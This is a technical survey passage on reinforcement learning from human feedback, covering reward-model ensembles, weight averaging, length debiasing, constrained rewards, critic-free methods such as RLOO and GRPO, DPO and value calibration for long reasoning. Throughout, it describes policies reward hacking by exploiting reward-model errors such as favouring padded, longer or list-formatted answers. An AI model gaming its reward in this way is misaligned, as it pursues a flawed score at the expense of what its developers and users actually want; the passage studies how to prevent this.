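If errors differ between reward models, several of them together should be harder to fool than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data, with different random initial weights in the output layer and a different data order, and tried three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

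$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - w\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The last is uncertainty-weighted scoring, which subtracts $w$ times the variance of the models' scores from their mean. Suppose four models score a response 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, and a fifth scores it 3.8. Its mean score is 1.6, its worst-case score is 0.9, and with $w = 0.5$ its uncertainty-weighted score is 0.99. A second response that all five models score close to 1.5 ranks lower than the first on the mean but higher on the other two measures. A policy trained on the mean can therefore still gain reward by exploiting a single faulty model.

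The tests followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxy reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs, the team flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling on noisy labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score by about 75% over the average single model. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no over-optimisation up to $n = 12{,}500$, but scoring by the ensemble mean led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy.

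Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of weight 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The KL penalty and the ensemble therefore work better together than either does alone.

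Running an ensemble mainly requires more memory and computation. Five 7-billion-parameter reward models take 70 GB at 16-bit precision, compared with 14 GB for one, and all five must score every response.

The more serious weakness is that the models can share errors. If all five overrate long answers by the same amount, the minimum rises by that amount and their disagreement does not increase. Eisenstein and colleagues documented this problem in *Helping or Herding?* the same year. They found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were more robust than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both were better than a single model, but neither eliminated reward hacking. The policy could still exploit a feature that every member overrated, such as list formatting. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared a pretrained model and a dataset, so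 they were likely to share errors that came from either.

### One averaged reward model

Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative in *WARM* (2024). They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i.$$

Averaging the reward models' weights produces one network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. The averaged network works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay close enough that weights between theirs also work. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would usually produce a network that doesn't work. On summarisation, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model.

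When the weights differ only slightly, the averaged model's score is approximately the mean of the individual models' scores. Unlike the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores, it therefore does not directly penalize disagreement between the models. Averaging weakens errors that appear in only one run but preserves whatever the runs share, including any preference for longer responses.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) later compared both approaches under PPO, using ensembles of four reward models trained with different random seeds and a WARM model averaged from three. The paper's own method copies layers of a fine-tuned language model to make several "experts", trains them together as one reward model on preference data, and then merges them into an ordinary network. With 1.1-billion-parameter models, the stronger versions of this method generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles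 and WARM. But the method's gold scores still fell somewhat after their peak, so it had not solved the problem either.

This is weak evidence against the older methods. Fu and Xue were testing their own proposal, and their gold reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may have shared their errors. The reward models were also inaccurate. The single model scored the preferred response higher in only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs, which is worse than guessing, and the ensembles did so in about 55%. The results do agree with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

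### Taking length out of the score

When engineers know which feature a policy exploits, they can try to remove it from the reward. *ODIN* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for length by giving the reward model two output layers on top of one shared network. During training, the sum of their outputs $r_Q + r_L$ has to predict people's preferences. An additional loss

$$L_{\text{len}} = |\text{corr}(r_Q, \text{length})| - \text{corr}(r_L, \text{length})$$

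pushes $r_L$ to follow length and $r_Q$ to be unrelated to it. A further term discourages the two layers from using the same features. The team then discards $r_L$ and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

Length is difficult to remove from an ordinary reward model because the information is spread through the network. The second output captures the preference for length, so the first can explain people's choices without it. Chen and colleagues reported that the correlation between reward and length almost disappeared. They also compared policies across a range of response lengths, so that a policy could not appear better just by writing more, and their method gave better results at similar lengths.

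The method protects against one feature, which someone has to identify and measure beforehand. Length is easy to count, but there is no similarly simple measure for persuasive false quotations. Some answers also need to be longer, and a score unrelated to length may fail to reward the extra detail. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments with balanced WebGPT data, reward-model accuracy was near chance, which shows that removing a length preference can also remove most of the useful signal. Their technique was different, but this method carries the same risk.

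### Limits on each part of the reward

Moskovitz and colleagues left the reward models as they were and limited how much PPO could gain from each. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), they considered rewards made of several components, such as relevance and fluency. Each component is useful only up to some average value, beyond which further increases go with worse responses. If $\theta_i$ is that value for component $r_i$, one version of the method holds every component at its threshold by adjusting its weight $\mu_i$ during training:

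$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \eta\,\big(\theta_i - \mathbb{E}[r_i]\big).$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the policy's average reward on a component is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.01 and PPO optimizes that component more strongly. If the average is 0.7, the weight falls by 0.01. If the average stays above the threshold, the weight can become negative, and PPO then lowers the component. Ziegler and colleagues' controller for the KL penalty works similarly, but it keeps the policy at a chosen distance from the reference model, while these weights keep it at a chosen level of reward.

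The team tested the method on dialogue with GPT-2, using two automatic measures as the reward components and a separate evaluation score. The evaluation score declined under ordinary PPO, but constrained training avoided this. They also found that the right threshold for one component depended on its correlation with the other, so tuning each separately would give the wrong limits.

Finding the thresholds requires a trustworthy score of quality throughout training, which RLHF usually lacks. Moskovitz and colleagues could search for the thresholds during a single run because their evaluation score was automatic. With human judges, every step of the search would need new ratings. A limit on the average score also does not replace a limit on each response's score, because a few responses can earn extreme scores while the average stays at its threshold, as in the heavy-tailed example.

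## 2024: the case for training without a critic

Earlier remedies changed the KL penalty or the reward model but kept the critic. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF does not need a critic. PPO suits policies that start from random or weak weights, where gradients are noisy and one bad update can ruin the policy. RLHF starts from a language model that already writes well, so Ahmadian and colleagues suspected that the drawbacks of PPO's safeguards outweighed their benefits.

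### One response, one action

PPO treats every token as an action, but the reward model scores only the finished response. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treated the whole response as a single action. This allowed them to use REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response, and $b$ is a baseline that does not depend on the response. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same advantage. In the four-token example from the first section, PPO gave the tokens advantages of 0.35, 0.28, 0.51 and 0.27. REINFORCE would give each token the total reward, 0.90, minus $b$.

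Averaged over many responses, this gradient equals one computed token by token with a perfect critic. But in any single response it also reinforces tokens that made no difference, and this noise cancels out only over many samples.

How noisy the gradient estimates are depends on the policy. In a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had more than 90%. Because so few continuations were plausible, Ahmadian and colleagues expected gradients to vary much less than the vocabulary size suggests. REINFORCE's earlier failures on language tasks involved policies that started from random or weak weights.

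They tested this by running PPO on dialogue with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$. At 1, the critic's later forecasts drop out of the advantage. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss terms, and removing it did no harm, partly because they took only two gradient steps per batch, which left the policy little time to drift.

The other argument against the critic was the compute and memory needed to train a second large model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) added in *DeepSeekMath* that it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token is scored.

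### A baseline from the group

Both teams replaced the critic with a group baseline. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's reward is compared with those of the others. Ahmadian and colleagues used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the *other* responses:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Shao and colleagues proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

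$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.37.

| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
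| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

Both methods reinforce the same responses. GRPO's baseline includes the response's own reward, which biases the gradient, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO*. Without the division, this bias would be harmless because it would only shrink the average gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its proper size, or three-quarters for a group of four, without changing its direction.

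Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts. If the four rewards were 0.602, 0.604, 0.606 and 0.612, the RLOO advantages would be a hundred times smaller than in the table, and the GRPO advantages would be the same. With a learned reward model, differences this small are probably noise, yet GRPO gives them the same weight as large ones.

The effect also occurs with pass/fail rewards. If 32 of 64 responses are correct, dividing by the standard deviation doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, the division multiplies them by eight, and the correct response gets an advantage of 7.9. If only one is wrong, the multiplier is the same, and the wrong response gets an advantage of −7.9. Compared with RLOO, GRPO therefore puts extra weight on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always gets right.

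If all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero under both methods, and the prompt gives the policy no reward signal. GRPO would also divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). A critic would still provide a signal. If it predicted 0.7 and all four responses earned 1, each would have an advantage of 0.3.

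### What the first experiments showed

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 work and on Anthropic's dialogue data. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the reference summaries or the preferred responses in the dialogue data.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
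| RLOO, four responses | the other three rewards | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | average of past rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | learned, at each token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | critic | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

Vanilla policy gradient (third row) still learns a baseline for every token, but it uses $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping. On Llama it beat PPO by 20 points, and removing the learned baseline added only 3 more, so most of the gain came from simplifying PPO's update. RLOO's further gain came from sampling several responses per prompt, which takes extra generation time.

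The PPO run on Llama also seems to have failed. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, and a judge choosing the more helpful response is unlikely to favour one that short. The team tried only two learning rates for PPO. The experiments are good evidence that simple methods work on short responses, but a poor estimate of how far they outperform a well-tuned PPO.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective, gives every token in a response the same advantage, and puts the KL penalty in the loss, using the estimate $K_3$ from the previous section:

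$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta K_3\Big)\right].$$

The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a 100-token wrong answer with the same advantage.

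Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses per question and a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). These gains are relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether PPO would have done worse.

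DeepSeek adopted GRPO for its large general model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Later work often replaced the learned reward model with a rule that checks the answer, and some of it, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also dropped the KL penalty. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more responses per prompt than other RLHF methods, because the group is its only basis for estimating the expected reward. Some of the computation saved by removing the critic therefore goes into generating the extra responses.

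### How badly the critic ranked the next step

Kazemnejad and colleagues directly tested how accurate PPO's critic was. A language model can resume from any unfinished response, so they could estimate the value of a partial solution by having the policy finish it 256 times and calculating the fraction that were correct. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03.

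The runs used mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and no learned reward model. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched widely for good PPO settings, and the critic scored well on the usual measure, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic was about as accurate as chance at identifying the one with the highest reference value for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. They suspected that it had memorised familiar openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed.

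A critic can have a high explained variance and still be unable to rank steps. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems about 10% of the time and the other half about 90% of the time, and a good or bad next step raises or lowers these chances by 5 points. A critic that outputs only 0.1 for the hard problems and 0.9 for the easy ones would have an explained variance of 0.98 against the true values, even though it gives good and bad steps on the same problem the same value.

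Their replacement, VinePPO, estimates values during training in the same way, but with only $K = 9$ continuations:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

where $\eta_k$ is a fresh continuation from $s_t$. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and six succeed after it, the step's advantage is 0.33. To save computation, all the tokens in a reasoning step share one advantage. Nine samples give a noisy estimate, with a standard error of up to 0.17, but one that is right on average. It also identified the best of the five next steps with high accuracy.

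VinePPO took longer per update than PPO but reached PPO's best accuracy sooner. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model on MATH, each update took 380 seconds instead of 80, but VinePPO needed a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time.

Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate values, but the two methods also seem to differ in how they use the final result. Their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so each advantage contained the final result of one response, while VinePPO takes the difference between two averages. VinePPO therefore removes much of the noise from the final result, as well as the noise from a poor critic.

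VinePPO also outperformed RLOO and GRPO, which complicates the case for treating a response as one action. Those two methods needed a KL weight of 0.003 for stable training, 30 times the weight used for PPO, so dropping the critic alone did not make training stable. Knowing which steps helped was evidently useful on these problems, and PPO's critic failed to identify them. This knowledge may be less useful for short conversational replies. In 2026 researchers returned to the question of when a critic is worth training.

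### The reward model's errors remain

A group baseline cancels only the part of the reward model's error that is the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose four answers are equally good and deserve 0.6, but the reward model gives one of them 1.0 because it is padded. RLOO gives the padded answer an advantage of 0.40 and the others −0.13. GRPO gives it 1.73 and the others −0.58, and would give the same advantages if the padding had added only 0.04 to the reward.

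Removing the critic therefore eliminates one source of misleading advantages but leaves the reward model just as exploitable. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied over-optimisation. Shao and colleagues expected the reward model to become outdated as the policy changed. In one version of GRPO, they kept training the reward model on the policy's new responses, mixed with 10% older data, and reset the reference model to the current policy at each round.

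### Dropping the reward model too

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. It has no critic or separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. It relies on the previous section's expression for the reward in terms of the best policy under a KL penalty, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with $Z$, which is impossible to compute in practice, cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward-model loss into a loss for the policy:

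$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3, the difference is 5. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. The loss would be the same if the log probabilities had fallen by 3 and 8 respectively, but both responses would then be less likely, and the probability they lost would have gone to text that nobody compared.

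In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues gave an extreme example of this weakness, with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first to the second. A policy that gives the first response 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. PPO would never choose this policy, because giving the third response any probability makes the KL penalty infinite. Real language models give every text some probability, so the penalty would be large rather than infinite. The team also proved that any policy PPO can reach by exploiting a learned reward model minimises the DPO loss.

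### PPO against DPO

DPO needs much less compute than PPO and is easier to run, and by early 2024 it led many academic benchmarks. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue tests, DPO beat PPO by 61.9% to 32.0% on Llama. But when Xu and colleagues compared the two on the same dialogue dataset with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties.

The gap was larger in programming, where tests check the code, so no learned reward model is needed. These experiments mostly used iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new programs and the tests sort them into preferred and rejected ones. The table shows the share of problems solved by a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model.

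| Test | Supervised model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, interview | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| APPS, competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Ordinary DPO solved no problems on CodeContests and produced many meaningless code fragments. But PPO's advantage depended on model size, and at 7 billion parameters PPO did slightly worse than the supervised model on APPS.

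PPO's performance depended even more on tuning. The first version solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%. A team that had stopped at the first version would have concluded that DPO was better. The last change also means that the KL penalty keeps the policy less close to the original model, which is less risky when tests supply the reward than when a learned reward model does.

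Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods more evenly, using Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one policy with DPO, and another with PPO and a reward model built from the same data. PPO had the higher average score on all five, but by only 0.7 points overall. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but almost all of that gain came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, on which DPO had done badly.

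The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Better reward models helped less than Ivison and colleagues expected. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

Neither study shows that PPO needs its critic. Unlike DPO, PPO uses a separate reward and learns from the policy's current responses, but so does RLOO, which has no critic. RLOO beat DPO on all three tasks in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, and iterative DPO improved on ordinary DPO in several of Xu and colleagues' tests. Both results suggest that learning from current responses helps.

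### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov had also led the work that introduced DPO. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in log ratios. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

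For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With weak KL constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was the least affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, also fitted these win rates. A quadratic in $d$, which they had used for best-of-$n$ sampling, fitted about as well, so the result is only limited evidence for the logarithmic formula.

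Policy size mattered here, although it had made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and began to decline almost immediately. This is probably because the policy's own log ratios serve as the reward model in DPO, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model, and over-optimisation had also begun sooner with small reward models in the earlier work. The small model's log ratios also followed length much more closely than those of the larger models. Correcting for length in the loss did not prevent the decline, so the policies must also have been exploiting other features.

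For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the win rate and how accurately the policy's log ratios predicted people's preferences. Training loss was no better a predictor of win rate. These runs had no critic and no separate reward model, so neither can have caused the decline in win rate. Like PPO-based RLHF, they relied on a limited set of comparisons, which provides little information about a policy's outputs once they no longer resemble the compared texts.

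## 2025: why the critic failed on long reasoning

The critic's weaknesses became much more serious when language models began to reason at length. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 popularised the long chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem, checks its steps and often starts again before giving an answer. Researchers train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. A rule checks the final answer against a known solution, so no learned reward model is needed. Responses can run to thousands of tokens, compared with about 50 in the summarisation experiments.

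Many teams also drop the KL penalty. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, set its weight to zero because they considered a rule-based reward harder to hack than a learned reward model. Another reason, given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is that PPO applies the penalty at every token, which may discourage long responses. If $\beta$ is 0.02 and the log ratio averages 0.01 per token, a 50-token summary loses 0.01 from its reward, while a 10,000-token solution loses 2, twice the typical reward for a correct answer.

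### Responses that shrank

Yuan and colleagues at the Chinese technology company ByteDance fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a few dozen examples of long reasoning. They then ran PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 difficult problems a year.

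The policy and critic shared a $\lambda$ of 0.95, and the critic started from the weights of a reward model. Both settings were standard in RLHF. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, had also started its critic from a general reward model when training on automatically checked answers.

Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME fell. The reward rule checked only the final answer and was unlikely to favour any particular length, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages. They found that tokens earlier in a response tended to have higher advantages.

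### A critic that starts too low

Training constrains a reward model's output only at the end of a response. Huang and colleagues had noticed that its outputs at earlier positions are mostly negative and tend to be lower the less complete the text is. In one of their example summaries, the output rises from −4.63 to 0.65 over the last five tokens. A critic copied from the reward model therefore starts out assigning values that are far too low to unfinished text.

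The table uses invented numbers to show the effect. The policy solves the problem half the time, so the expected reward is 0 throughout. The critic's forecasts start at −1 and rise evenly towards 0 over a response of five tokens.

| Token | Correct value | Critic's forecast | Average one-step error | Average advantage ($\lambda = 0.95$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
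| 3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

With a correct critic, every advantage in the last column would average zero. Here each step looks like a small success because the critic's forecast rises as the text becomes more complete. GAE adds up these false successes backwards from the end, so the first token receives the most credit.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to this pattern, but their explanation leaves out a step. Errors in the critic's forecast at the current token, which is subtracted as a baseline, average out over many samples, so the lasting bias comes from its forecasts at later tokens. Suppose the policy can finish in 5, 100 or 1,000 tokens with the same chance of success, and the critic's forecasts rise evenly from −1 to 0 each time. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token's average advantage is 0.90 for the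 5-token response, 0.20 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 1,000. PPO therefore favours tokens that lead to a quick finish. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage would be 1.0 for all three, and this preference would disappear.

### A final reward that fades

The second problem affects how the critic learns during training. When the only reward $r$ comes at the end and $k$ tokens remain after token $t$, the GAE target for the critic is

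$$\hat R_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda^{l-1}\, V(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{k}\, r.$$

The weights add up to 1, so the target is a weighted average of the critic's own later forecasts and the real reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the real reward has a weight of 0.36 when it is 20 tokens away, about 0.006 at 100 tokens, and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000 tokens. The forecasts in the target are, on average, about 20 tokens ahead.

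Early in a long response, the critic therefore learns almost entirely from its own forecasts, so any bias it started with carries over into its targets. The reward for a correct answer can still affect these early forecasts, because the forecast near the end improves first, then the one before it, and so on. But it would take roughly fifty such steps to cover 1,000 tokens, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

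Setting $\lambda = 1$ for the critic removes its own forecasts from the target, leaving $\hat R_t = r$ at every token. The critic then learns to predict the final reward from the text so far, an ordinary regression problem whose targets don't shift when the critic's weights change. Individual targets are noisy. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the targets are 1 and −1, and none equals the average of 0. But squared error is smallest at the average, so the noise cancels out with enough data.

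Noise does more harm in the policy update than in the critic's, because it directly changes which tokens PPO reinforces. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces that noise, so Yuan and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages and $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets. They call this decoupled GAE.

When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the critic's later forecasts bias the policy gradient, because the advantages include those forecasts. The smaller $\lambda$ is therefore safe only if the critic is reasonably accurate. The paper presents a derivation to show that combining the two $\lambda$ values adds no bias whatever critic is used, but this is true only of the forecast subtracted at the current token.

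A critic is hard to make accurate on long reasoning, even with good targets. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that the model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so a partial solution can be a poor guide to the final answer.

### Training the critic first

To correct the critic's starting point, Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on the responses' final rewards. They called this value pretraining and combined it with decoupled GAE in Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). After value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

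Zheng and colleagues had included a critic warm-up in PPO-max in 2023, but Yuan and colleagues argue that a brief warm-up is not enough. In their runs, the critic's loss first dropped quickly, which they interpret as its forecasts moving into the right range. The loss then fell slowly as the critic learned which tokens made success more likely. After 100 steps of PPO, the policy scored 20.6% on AIME when the critic had been pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. They suspected overfitting at 150 steps, but scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were almost the same with 100 and 150.

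The table gives the average share of AIME problems solved in one attempt. The context length limits the prompt and response together.

| Method | 8k tokens of context | 16k tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | – |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

At the shorter context length, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9. Yuan and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the second figure comes from the longer context, where their results table gives 48.8. VC-PPO's advantage over GRPO appeared mainly on AIME. At 16k tokens the two methods were nearly level on Codeforces programming (12.8% for VC-PPO and 12.6% for GRPO), and GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA.

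With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the team varied the policy's $\lambda$. AIME scores were 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. This supports setting the policy's $\lambda$ slightly below 1.

It is less clear how much value pretraining and decoupled GAE each contribute. The run labelled as lacking decoupled GAE has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with the policy's $\lambda$ at 1, so it probably used 1 for both networks. If so, it doesn't test what happens when the critic's $\lambda$ is set back to 0.95 and the reward signal in its targets decays. The ablation table also has no run with decoupled GAE but without value pretraining.

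### VAPO and a λ that depends on length

A month later, many of the same researchers published a larger study. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both remedies but questioned the policy's fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. In a response of 10,000 tokens, that value still gives most of the weight to the next 20 or so. They made the look-ahead proportional to the response's length $l$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda_{\text{policy}}} = \alpha l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

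With their setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, the look-ahead is 5% of the response.

| Response length (tokens) | $\lambda_{\text{policy}}$ | Look-ahead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 |

Responses shorter than 400 tokens therefore get a smaller $\lambda$ than usual, which reduces noise, and longer ones get a larger $\lambda$, which reduces the influence of the critic's errors. (At 20 tokens the formula gives zero, and below that a negative number, so code needs a lower limit.)

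Length-adaptive GAE does not carry the final reward back to the start of a response. For long responses, the reward's weight in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, whatever the length. Early tokens still get their credit from changes in the critic's forecasts, so the method depends on a well-trained critic, which in turn depends on its own $\lambda$ of 1. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists an adaptive rule with a theoretical guarantee as future work.

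Yue and colleagues started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary PPO finished with a score of 5 on AIME 2024, while the full method scored 60. The ordinary PPO model's responses gave an answer without any reasoning. They then removed each of the full method's seven changes in turn.

| Change removed | What it does | AIME 2024 score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | trains the critic for 50 steps before the policy | 11 |
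| Decoupled GAE | uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets | 33 |
| Length-adaptive GAE | sets the policy's $\lambda$ by response length | 45 |
| Higher upper clip | lets a token's probability ratio reach 1.28 instead of 1.2 | 46 |
| Token-level loss | gives every token in the batch equal weight | 53 |
| Positive-example loss | adds supervised training on the policy's own correct answers | 54 |
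| Group sampling | samples 16 responses for each of 512 prompts instead of one for each of 8,192 | 55 |

The biggest drops in score came from removing the two changes that correct the critic, and the collapse returned without value pretraining. The earlier paper did not include this ablation. The individual drops add up to 123 points, but the whole method gained only 55 over ordinary PPO. The changes evidently depend on one another, so no single row shows how much a change would add to ordinary PPO on its own.

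VAPO also beat DAPO, a critic-free method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, which scored 50 from the same base model. Part of this lead may come from VAPO's positive-example loss, which a critic-free method could also use. Without that loss, VAPO scored 54. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) also compared the two methods, using a model with 150 billion parameters and a limited number of steps. VAPO scored 79% and DAPO 73%.

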